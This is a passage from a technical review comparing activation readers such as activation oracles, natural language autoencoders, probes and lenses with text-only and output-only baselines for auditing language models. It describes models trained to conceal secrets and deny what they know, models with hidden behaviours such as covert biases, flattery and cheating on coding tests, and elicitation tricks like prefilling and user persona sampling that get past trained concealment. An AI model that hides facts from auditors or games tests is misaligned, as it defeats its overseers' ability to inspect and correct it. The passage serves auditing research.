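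LIT's lead on athletes remains unexplained. The paper suggests that text-only models are at a disadvantage because their answers are wordy and often run past the 20-token limit. If so, training a text-only model to answer briefly should have closed the gap. But when a Llama was fine-tuned on LatentQA's questions with text in place of the activations, it named the right sport only 39% of the time on the rebuilt texts, well below the untrained model's 76%.

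A single activation preserves much less of the wording. The best inverter got a BLEU score of 13 from one activation. It changed a film's release date from May 2 to September 23, 2003, and replaced Pizza Hut Park with the Emirates Stadium. An ordinary Llama given these rough copies still averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes averaged about 0.1 when it had one activation from the same layer and one attempt. Its score of 0.38 in the table comes from one attempt for each layer of the reader's model. That score is also unstable, as running the same evaluation in a different order raised it to 0.49.

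Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. Ministral's text-only score shows that it had learned most of the facts, but from Llama's activations it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 in the six categories, and it answered "Japan" for the paella text. General knowledge is not enough if the reader can't recover what the text was about. The paper leaves open whether better training would have helped. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* suggests that better training can help, because a small Qwen model with a trained adapter recovered much of the content of short texts from Llama's activations.

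### Invented people

When the subject model and the reader know the same public facts, a correct answer doesn't show which model supplied it. To address this, Li and colleagues invented the 72 people described earlier and fine-tuned the subject model on about 500 texts per person. They then took its activations from the sentence "My name is [person's name]" and asked the reader about six attributes, such as country and favourite food.

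In the first version of the data, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. LIT named the right country 72% of the time with Llama, compared with 36% for the text-only model, and 100% with Ministral, compared with 3%. On the shuffled version, LIT's accuracy on country fell to 3% with Llama and 1% with Ministral, because it had been guessing from the names. The text-only models could have done the same, but many of their answers were refusals or ran over the length limit. Beating a text-only baseline is therefore weak evidence of privileged information if the baseline model is bad at the answer format.

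Patchscopes scored 0.24 and 0.27 on favourite sports and board games in the shuffled data. Li and colleagues suspected that these scores came from lucky hits, so they also gave a text-only Llama as many attempts as Patchscopes gets. It scored 0.19 on both attributes, so the extra attempts can account for most of Patchscopes' scores.

A third version uses invented names and invented answers, such as a person called Thexyx Wyryx whose favourite food is braiseroast. Every method scored zero. The subject model had learned these facts, since it completed sentences about the same people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But the activations may not have contained them, because "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" doesn't require the subject model to retrieve a favourite food.

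In a larger test with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of 160 people, and it averaged 25% on the other 40. They also taught the reader's model the facts about the 160 people before training it to read activations, and it averaged 24% on the 40 it hadn't learned about. They take this as a sign that a reader may need the same knowledge as its subject model. The reader could learn from those facts which answers exist, but not the right answer for each of the other 40 people. Both averages are above the 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common answers, so some of the information may have come from the activations. We can't tell how much without a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

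One experiment did extract information that the text doesn't contain. The prompt listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is", so only a model that had learned the shuffled data could identify the person. A reader without that training never produced a full name, but it produced part of the right name 14% of the time from the last two layers tested. It scored zero when the subject model had not learned the shuffled data either, so the information came from the subject model. The subject model was about to write the person's first name, and the reader seems to have picked up this next token. The paper says the logit lens may be a better choice for reading next tokens.

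### Tests that the text-only model lost

The researchers who ran the Falun Gong and Tiananmen prompts described earlier also compared public activation oracles with text-only models. On most prompts about the censored topics, an ordinary Qwen given the conversation transcript did about as well as the oracle. On Falun Gong and the camps in Xinjiang, it gave more detail than the oracle about what the subject model was leaving out.

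The oracle scored 66% on a multiple-choice test about reasoning, and the text-only model scored 47%. Each question concerned a point where the subject model had just changed course, and offered four descriptions of the kind of change. The text-only model received only the tokens whose activations the oracle was reading, usually a punctuation mark and the word "Wait". The test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers and could easily be luck. The text-only model's 47% is also surprising, because it had so little text and guessing gives 25%. Either that was luck too, or the wording of the options gave some answers away.

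The oracle was also better than the text-only model at predicting neighbouring tokens in the subject model's reasoning. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was 0.38 for the next tokens, compared with 0.30 for the text-only model. For the previous tokens, the oracle scored 0.45 and the text-only model scored 0.20.

The oracle beat the text-only model in these tests, so the text-only score is not a ceiling. But the results aren't evidence of privileged information. The previous tokens are part of the text that the subject model has already processed, so a text-only model with the whole transcript could copy them. The oracle's 0.45 measures text inversion, which it was trained to do. About 600,000 of its million training examples required it to produce the words before or after a position.

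The amount of text given to the baseline greatly affects its accuracy. In another test, the methods had to explain why the subject model was about to backtrack. A text-only model got 0 of 181 cases right when given just the tokens at the turning point, and 51 when also given the user's prompt. About 10% of the oracle's own answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

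The oracle outperformed the text baseline most convincingly on steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. The researchers added a direction associated with pirates. At low strength, the subject model's output barely changed, and a language model given that output detected nothing unusual, but the oracle detected the change. The text was insufficient because the researchers had altered the activations directly. Normally, the input text and the subject model's weights completely determine the activations.

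### Information that a reader can use

Comparing the activation with the text raises a theoretical problem. Let $T$ be the input text, $A$ the activation and $Y$ the correct answer. The subject model computes $A$ from $T$ and its weights, so a predictor with the text, the weights and unlimited computing power could compute $A$ too. Giving this predictor $A$ can't reduce its uncertainty about $Y$, so in the usual sense of information theory, the activation gives it no information beyond the text.

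In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) disagree with researchers who have concluded from a similar argument that training classifiers on activations is not meaningful. They explain why with an analogy to encryption. An encrypted document and its plain version contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader who can't break the encryption learns much more from the plain version. A language model's layers may similarly make an answer easier to extract from a text without adding information.

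To measure this, one has to restrict the predictors. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers or all models that one can get by fine-tuning a particular 8B model. The uncertainty that remains after seeing an input $R$ is the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big]$$

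Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct answer after seeing $R$. The usable information that the activation adds to the text is then

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to Y\mid T)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T,A)$$

Suppose the subject model is working on a quiz question about either history or chemistry and will choose option A or B. All four combinations are equally likely, and the auditor asks for both the topic and the choice. The predictors can recognise the topic from the text but can't solve the question or simulate the subject model. The activation contains a good signal about the choice and a weak one about the topic. Assume that the predictors' confidence matches their accuracy and that their errors on the topic and the choice are independent.

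| Input to the predictor | Topic right | Choice right | Both right | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| Activation | 60% | 80% | 48% | 1.69 bits |
| Text and activation | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0.72 bits |

From the text alone, a predictor knows the topic but considers both options for the choice equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Adding the activation reduces this to $-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2=0.72$ bits, so the activation adds 0.28 bits of usable information. A predictor that could run the subject model would already know the choice from the text, so the activation would add 0 bits.

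The usual text-only comparison uses only the first two rows and would show the reader losing by 48% to 50%, even though the activation contains useful information that the predictors can't get from the text. The reader loses because it is bad at recovering something the auditor could have read in the transcript. To estimate the conditional quantity, the auditor should give the reader the text in both runs and the activation in only one.

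Hewitt and colleagues did this with linear classifiers on ELMo, an older language model. They trained one classifier on a word's input-layer vector together with its vector from a later layer, and another on the input-layer vector with zeros in place of the later one. For parts of speech, when each layer was scored separately and the input layer's score was subtracted, usable information appeared to fall from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between ELMo's two upper layers. The conditional method, which compares the two classifiers above, gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the input layer already supplied.

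The result always depends on the chosen family of predictors. A more capable text-only model can work out more from the same text, so the same activation may add less. The result also depends on whether the predictor has access to the subject model's weights, because a secret added by fine-tuning may not appear in any input text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts through copies of a model, each fine-tuned on a different secret word. The explanations named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

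### How AObench limits text inversion

The choice of benchmark tasks can also reduce the problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends tasks that a good oracle should be able to do but that would be hard for a model given only the text, and advises checking directly that they are hard for such a model. AObench, the paper's set of eleven evaluations, follows this approach as far as possible.

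Several of its tasks ask about things the subject model hasn't written. In one, the oracle predicts which answer the model would give to an exam question if someone interrupted its reasoning. In another, the oracle predicts whether the model is about to revise its approach. Other tasks involve sycophancy, missing information that the model hasn't noticed, or the secret word in Taboo. The text can still help with some of these, since a capable model may be able to solve the exam question itself. A few tasks don't resist text inversion at all. For example, anyone with the text can tell whether a problem is about geometry or physics, but the task still catches oracles that get it badly wrong.

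The task the paper considers especially promising takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. An oracle that reconstructs only the tokens at those positions will fail, but one that recovers earlier text can still pass because the activations also carry traces of that text. This pattern appeared in tests on public oracles, where researchers edited the subject model's earlier reasoning but kept the tokens at the turning point the same. In one case, the model originally checked a product with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed correctly, but "units digit" appeared just before the turning point. Across 15 edited transcripts, every answer that changed correctly repeated a keyword from just before the turning point.

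AObench adjusts each task's score for chance but doesn't subtract what a text-only model would get, so the increase from 0.244 to 0.435 described earlier could include some improvement in text inversion. The largest single contribution came from replacing LatentQA with new training questions, which raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. To create them, a language model split the subject model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Since these questions were designed to make text inversion less useful, this part of the gain is probably not just better inversion, although the benchmark scores can't show this.

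The paper reports a text-only comparison for one task, which is to explain why the subject model is about to backtrack. The baseline was Qwen3-8B with the full text. With only the last activation, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5, below the baseline. It matched the baseline at about 20 activations and beat it at 50, though its score of 2.10 was still low. Whether the oracle beats the baseline therefore depends on how many activations it gets, which is why AObench uses at least 20 by default.

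This baseline had all the text but none of the oracle's training. In a footnote, the paper describes an early attempt at a stricter baseline with both, in which a model received everything in the context window instead of the activations and trained on the same objective as the oracle. It performed about as well as the oracle, but the researchers ran the experiment only once and say they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. The theory would still predict this result, because the text-trained model is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model and can compute much the same activations as it processes the text. If the result holds up, the activations add little usable information for a predictor of this kind.

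### When the text is unavailable

Supporters of activation readers can reply that text inversion is useful in itself, and that a reader that only recovers text is valuable when the text is unavailable. According to the same footnote, if the text-trained model matched the oracle on every task, the oracle would have no advantage for monitoring, but it could still show whether a specific activation contains some piece of information and help with auditing different models.

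An auditor who extracts a model's activations usually has the text too, having just run the model on it. The text could be missing if someone had stored the activations and deleted the conversation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also predicts that oracles will be valuable for models that reason in their activations without writing down the steps. But a tool that can only recover text wouldn't help much there, because those steps were never in the text.

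When text recovery is useful, an activation oracle competes with tools built for that purpose. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* compares them. Its inverter (the text-reconstructing reader described earlier) rebuilt texts of up to 64 tokens, each from one activation at the end of the text. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then answered one question about the general meaning and one about a detail, using only the rebuilt text. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the inverter based on Qwen3-4B scored 0.624 out of 1, compared with 0.475 for LatentQA and 0.423 for an activation oracle. The inverter had scored only 0.389 before additional training, which rewarded it when Qwen3-32B could answer questions correctly from its reconstructions.

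The test favoured the inverter in two ways. Qwen3-32B provided the rewards during training, answered the questions and graded the results, so the inverter may have adapted to that model. The oracle and LatentQA answered with an 8B model. The inverter's texts also became repetitive, and in 37% of them at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. Still, the result weakens the case for using an activation oracle to recover lost text. The inverter recovered text better in this test, and an auditor can inspect its output before asking questions.

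Neither method makes the recovered text reliable. The paper reports that, on clinical summaries, its inverter invented patients' names far less often than the question-trained readers did. But with an average of 0.624, many of its answers were still incomplete or wrong. An auditor who needs the reader because the original text is gone can't check the output for invented names or wrong dates.

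## Asking the model itself and other methods that use only its outputs

When fine-tuning has put a fact into the subject model's weights, as with the word "gold", a text-only baseline is too easy to beat, because the input text may contain no evidence of the fact. But the auditor can also question the subject model, and its answers can reveal the fact because they depend on its weights. Methods that send the model text and examine its replies, which many papers call black-box methods, are therefore the natural baselines for a reader on auditing tasks, where the aim is to uncover a fact or habit that training has added.

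### Ways of getting an answer

The simplest method is to ask the model directly. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* used several wordings of the direct question as its first baseline. A model trained to keep a secret will usually refuse, but the auditor can ask again. If each reply has a 4% chance of revealing the secret, at least one of fifty independent replies will reveal it 87% of the time. The auditor still has to recognise the right reply, and asking again helps little if training has reduced the chance per reply to nearly zero.

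In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. Training taught the model to conceal the secret when it responds as the assistant, so it may not conceal it when it writes as someone else. Text completion drops the chat format. Many-shot prompting fills the prompt with example dialogues in which an assistant reveals its secrets.

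An investigating agent is a language model that combines these methods. It questions the subject model over many turns, forms hypotheses and follows up on them.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* compared most of these methods on three kinds of secret-keeping model. Prefilling and user persona sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the three. Many-shot prompting and high-temperature sampling (which makes replies more random) helped little. The small gains from high temperature came mainly from less coherent replies that contained clues, such as gender-specific emojis.

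### The activation oracle's four auditing tasks

Karvonen and colleagues took three of their four auditing tasks, Taboo, User Gender and Secret Side Constraint, from that benchmark. In User Gender, the subject model gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another copy, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. In Secret Side Constraint, the prompt contains an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, and the model follows it without revealing it. The fourth task is to work out what a model learned from fine-tuning on harmful advice.

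| Task | Activation oracle | Best earlier reader | Best output-only method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 21% | 4% | No better than the oracle |
| User Gender | 97% | Lower than the oracle | Over 90%, no better than the oracle |
| Secret Side Constraint | 59% | 52% | Over 90% |
| Harmful advice (graded 1 to 5) | About 2 | About 2 | Slightly lower |

For the three secrets, the researchers gave the subject model a prompt asking for the secret, such as "What gender do you have on file for me?", then gave the oracle the resulting activations and one question. They wrote two questions per task and used the one that did better on validation prompts. The scores for the other methods come from the earlier benchmark, where a separate small model guessed the secret. For Taboo and User Gender, the small model was Gemma 3 4B, which received either the output of an interpretability tool or a new reply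 obtained by prefilling or a similar method.

The oracle clearly lost on Secret Side Constraint. The task also doesn't fit the usual reason for auditing with a reader, because the secret is in the prompt, encoded in Base64. Anyone can decode Base64, although Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. The benchmark uses Llama 3.1 8B as the guesser because it can't decode Base64, which the designers say prevents a trivial solution. A more capable text-only model would probably beat every method in the table.

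The oracle's win on Taboo is narrower than the table suggests. Prefilling fails there because fine-tuning strongly suppressed the secret word in English. It succeeded notably more often when the benchmark's researchers combined it with a request for the word in another language, but that result is in an appendix, and Karvonen and colleagues compared their oracle only with the main results. The earlier Taboo scores also average over three secret words, while Karvonen and colleagues describe a set of twenty, and accuracy can vary greatly between words.

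Direct demands for the secret also put tools that read activations at a disadvantage. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a model can refuse such a demand without retrieving the secret, so the activations contain it in only some runs. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped the guesser more on ordinary prompts, where the Taboo model gives hints. These tools gave no benefit on Taboo or User Gender when applied to the original model, before fine-tuning, so the help came from what fine-tuning had added.

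For the harmful-advice task, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or the promotion of dangerous sports, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the first ten tokens of a harmless prompt. An agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's descriptions and proposed what the fine-tuning had been about. A second model graded the proposal from 1 to 5, where 2 means that it named the right topic but gave no sign that anything was wrong with the advice. Only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its topic, so it is unclear whether any method could have scored far above 2. The task barely separates the methods because there is so little room between 1 and 2.

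### AuditBench

In the secret-keeping tasks, the guesser is told what kind of secret to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) removed most of that help. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours are obvious in conversation, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

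Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from sample conversations and two from invented documents that describe a model behaving that way. One model in each pair was then trained on replies that don't confess, and the other was trained with a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions directly. The KTO models confess less.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had to submit ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and a run counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The agent could always chat with the subject model and set its system prompt, and in most runs it had one more tool. The table gives the success rates that cover all the models.

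| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. This matters because the agent used the plain tools poorly. It never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and it often prefilled words that the subject model would have written anyway.

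The five tools with access to activations were an activation oracle, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering. On the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Honesty steering did 11 points worse than chat alone on these models, while the other four tools averaged about 51%. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models.

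The activation oracle was one of the two strongest tools in the group and beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. On one model, chat alone detected a hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. The oracle raised this to 14, but two of the output-only tools with a helper each reached 15. The researchers had developed their tools on twelve models, including this one, so these figures may be somewhat too high. On the bias towards Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools with access to activations helped, while user persona sampling with a helper succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The model wrote user messages that claimed to come from Anthropic, so the agent knew where to look.

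Activation readers sometimes improved on plain chat, but they did not beat the best output-only tools. This result applies to a reader and an agent together, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe a gap between what a tool reveals and what the agent does with it. For example, when an agent investigated a model that cheats on coding tests, sparse autoencoders returned features about the input format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. A better agent might get more from the same reader, but it might also get more from chat.

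The ranking also depends on how the models were trained. Text completion suits models trained on documents because it prompts them to produce more of the same kind of document. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to elicit this way.

### Comparing a model with its original

Readers have done best against output-only methods when the auditor can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. The Activation Difference Lens, from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, is built for this. It runs both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions:

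$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the middle-layer activation at position $j$ of text $x$. The method turns $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens with Patchscopes and the logit lens. It also adds a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions. For example, a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking then mentions cake in a joke about a barista.

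Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and compared it with agents that could only prompt the two models. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent with the lens results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. If the 30-fold figure is a ratio of success rates, the prompting-only agents got the details right at most 3.3% of the time.

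The researchers treat their result partly as a warning. They suspect that the readable traces are a form of overfitting, caused by every fine-tuning example sharing a theme. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning mostly removed the traces. Karvonen and colleagues trained their models on such a mixture, and the lens scored only about 2 out of 5 on those models.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* compares the methods more directly. It reruns all of them in the same pipeline on the same three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and trains a new activation oracle for the comparison. The grades are again on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged over five runs.

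| Fine-tuned on | Difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three readers beat the prompting-only agent on average, though the oracle's lead on medical advice is well within the noise. The NLA did worst of the three, apparently because its descriptions open with a label for the genre of the text and mention the fine-tuning topic only in passing. The agent mistook the label, which appeared every time, for the main finding.

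The prompting-only agent could send five prompts to each model, while the paper lists the readers' agents as sending none. This is a real handicap for the NLA, which worked without the fine-tuned model writing any text. In the original pipeline, however, the difference lens's agent starts with the fine-tuned model's answers to twenty questions, with and without steering, forty outputs in all. An agent with five prompts and no hint of the topic may never ask about money or medicine. A fairer baseline would give the agent at least the twenty unsteered answers.

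Output-only comparison can also be more systematic than a short chat. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), an improved baseline used a language model to describe the behavioural differences between two models. It performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and typically found more abstract differences. Nobody has yet shown that the difference lens or an NLA beats this kind of baseline on the harmful-advice models.

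### The NLA audit and access to training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs on one model that other researchers had deliberately misaligned for auditing games. An agent had to find the root cause of the misalignment, which is harder than noticing odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA did this more effectively than the baseline agents. They could also succeed when they had no access to the data that had caused the misalignment and the NLA had not been trained on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast this with earlier work.

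An agent that can search that data may find the cause in the documents without needing the model's activations, so its success is weak evidence of how well its reader works. An auditor outside the company that trained the model will often lack the data, so the relevant comparison for that auditor is between agents without it. However, the benchmark has only one subject model, and AuditBench found that the ranking of tools depends heavily on how the subject model was trained.

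### What a fair comparison has to match

The number of queries is the most obvious thing to match. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* acknowledges that its auditor sees a single exchange, and that a person or a capable language model might uncover the same secrets over several turns. The count should include guesses as well as every output that reaches the investigator, whether from chat, steering or a helper model. An agent with ten guesses can name ten common faults without querying the subject model, and its success rate is a floor for AuditBench.

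Compute is harder to match because the methods use it at different times. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one H100 GPU to train their oracle for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200 hours for Llama 3.3 70B. The training compute per audit falls if the same oracle serves many fine-tuned models, as it did for the Taboo set. AuditBench's limit of 25,000 tokens excludes tool outputs, so it doesn't count the helper model's work or the oracle's five answers at each token position of fifty prompts. Results could differ if the methods were compared at equal total compute.

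The investigating model should be the same in every condition. On Taboo, the oracle used a 9B model to answer directly, while a 4B model guessed from the logit lens's tokens. Part of the difference between 21% and 4% may come from the guesser. The comparison of readers on the harmful-advice models avoids this problem because one agent interpreted every method's output.

Every method should also have the same access to the original model, the training data and any labelled models for tuning. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle did noticeably better on Taboo with one activation than with the whole sequence, but an auditor who doesn't already know the answers might not discover this. Output-only methods should get the same tuning. Many commercial interfaces don't allow prefilling or sampling the user's turn, but anyone who can extract a model's activations can do both, so output-only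 baselines should include both techniques when testing whether activation access is worth having.

### When the model will not or cannot answer

One objection to this comparison is that readers are meant for models that don't answer truthfully, and such a model's answers are worthless as a baseline. If the model were honest, the auditor could just ask it.

Results from Karvonen and colleagues give some support to the first half of the objection. In their version of the invented-people task, the fine-tuned models answered open questions, such as what someone's favourite sport is, with over 80% accuracy, compared with 14% for the oracles. Karvonen and colleagues also tried to detect errors in one model's description of the film *Her*, and asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well as using the oracle.

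Concealment alone doesn't make activation readers necessary. A dishonest model still acts on what it knows, so an auditor can learn from its behaviour without believing its claims. AuditBench's models rarely confess, yet the output-only tools did best. If concealment made activation readers necessary, they should also help more as models get better at it, but in AuditBench they helped less. On the models with the stronger training against confession, tools with access to activations did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone. However, the output-only tools also lost most of their advantage on the conversation-trained models in this group, where no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

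A model may also be honest but unable to report what it represents. The invented-people models are a mild case, because they could answer open questions but struggled with yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?" On these, their accuracy dropped to about 55%, close to chance, and the oracles for Qwen and Llama outperformed the models. An auditor who had tried only yes-or-no questions would have wrongly concluded that the oracles had found something the models couldn't say.

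In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) guarded against this by using 32 wordings. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen received either the text itself or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations from it. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Qwen answered in both conditions, so neither had the advantage of a stronger model.

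This is the best evidence that a reader can help when the model has no reason to hide anything. It doesn't show whether Qwen had already worked out the answer or the NLA inferred it from recovered text. An auditor who only wants the answer could instead use Claude Opus 4.8, which was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. Bazzani and Mossing note that an NLA would have less to add on such questions if the subject model were as capable as Opus.

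Readers have had less success on models without implanted secrets. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether they help predict if an edit to the prompt will change a model's behaviour. None of three activation-based tools improved on a predictor that had only the transcript, even after another model optimised each tool's prompts and settings overnight. The same kinds of tool gave clear gains on narrowly fine-tuned models. The paper notes that the tools' outputs usually mention both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never say that one causes the other. Among the claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output stated the causal link for only 0.6%.

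Readers and output-only methods can also work together, since one can suggest a cause that the other tests. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found NLA descriptions suggesting that the model took the user for a non-native speaker. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in one prompt, the model still replied in Russian, so the word "vodka" alone was not the cause. The descriptions eventually led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

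## Linear probes and token lenses as cheaper rivals

A linear probe or a token lens reads an activation by multiplying it by one or two matrices, without a second language model. If either one answers a question correctly as often as the oracle does, the oracle's extra training and fluent text don't help the auditor with that question.

### The formulas and what they need

Suppose the auditor has a list of $k$ possible answers. A linear probe scores them with a matrix $A$, which has one row per answer, and a list of offsets $b$:

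$$\text{probe}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}(A h_\ell+b)$$

The auditor learns $A$ and $b$ from labelled activations. For twenty secret words, this means collecting activations from models that hide each of the twenty, and the probe can't identify a word outside that set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this as the general weakness of supervised methods, which need labelled data for every concept and can't discover an unknown one.

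The logit lens needs no labels and no fitting, because it borrows the subject model's own output matrix $W_U$ and final normalisation step:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

At the last layer this is simply the model's output. At earlier layers it works only as far as those layers use the same coordinates as the last one. The J-lens corrects for the difference with the averaged matrix $J_\ell$ introduced earlier:

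$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),\qquad J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are token positions. *Silent Alarm* (2026) points out that the formula reduces to the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

Fitting $J_\ell$ takes a corpus and many backward passes. Each pass gives one row of the matrix, so a model with 4,096 numbers per activation needs 4,096 passes per text, or about four million for the thousand texts used in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The auditor does this once per model. After that, reading an activation takes a single matrix product, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). Fewer texts may be enough, and some models already have fitted lenses. *Silent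 Dissent* (2026) fitted a lens for a Gemma model on 100 text sequences and used ready-made lenses for Qwen and Llama from Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability tools.

In models like Llama and Qwen, the normalisation step applies fixed weights and divides the whole vector by a single number. The division doesn't change the order of the tokens, so all three methods rank answers by a linear function of the activation. The probe learns its row for "gold" from labelled examples, the logit lens takes it from the output matrix, and the J-lens takes it from the output matrix multiplied by $J_\ell$.

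The J-lens correction can make a large difference. In one example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a prompt told a model to keep a concept in mind without naming it, so the model wrote about the thud of a boot against "a sphere." At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a score of 0.54, while the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. But in another model from the same paper, Huginn-0125, the logit lens found the right word at every layer, though weakly, and the J-lens only sharpened the result.

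If either lens fails to find a word, that is weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent it. The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and in the last few it shows the next token instead. Unlike the template lens, it also covers only single tokens. The average used to compute $J_\ell$ mixes positions where the model is doing very different things, so *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* proposes a filtered version.

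### The two jobs of a probe

Comparing the oracle with a linear probe tests whether the auditor needed free text. Suppose the question is whether the subject model takes its user for a woman. A probe trained on labelled conversations returns a probability for each of the two possible answers. If the probe is as accurate as the oracle, generating an English sentence took more compute than this yes-or-no answer required. The oracle could still be worth having for questions that nobody anticipated, but its score on this question doesn't show that.

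A probe can also provide evidence about what was in the activation. When an oracle fails to name "gold", either the activation didn't contain the word or the oracle didn't extract it. If a probe can pick "gold" from twenty words using the same activations, the information was present in a form that one matrix can extract, and the oracle failed to extract it. Karvonen and colleagues' 14% on invented people is hard to interpret partly because they had no such evidence.

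A probe used as a rival needs different labels from a probe used as evidence. The rival should get only labels that a real auditor could collect, since otherwise it wins with help that nobody will have in practice. When the probe serves as evidence, it should get the true labels for the exact property in question, even if no auditor could ever get them. People often use one probe for both purposes, which makes its score hard to interpret.

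### Random labels as the probe's own floor

Researchers who used probes to study grammar in older language models found that high accuracy can come from the probe itself rather than the subject model. If an activation preserves its input, a flexible enough classifier with enough examples can learn any labelling of that input, including labellings unrelated to the subject model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a baseline for this effect.

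Their main example is tagging words in English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Top" might always count as a verb, whatever the sentence. There is no grammar left to find, so a probe can do well only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

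$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

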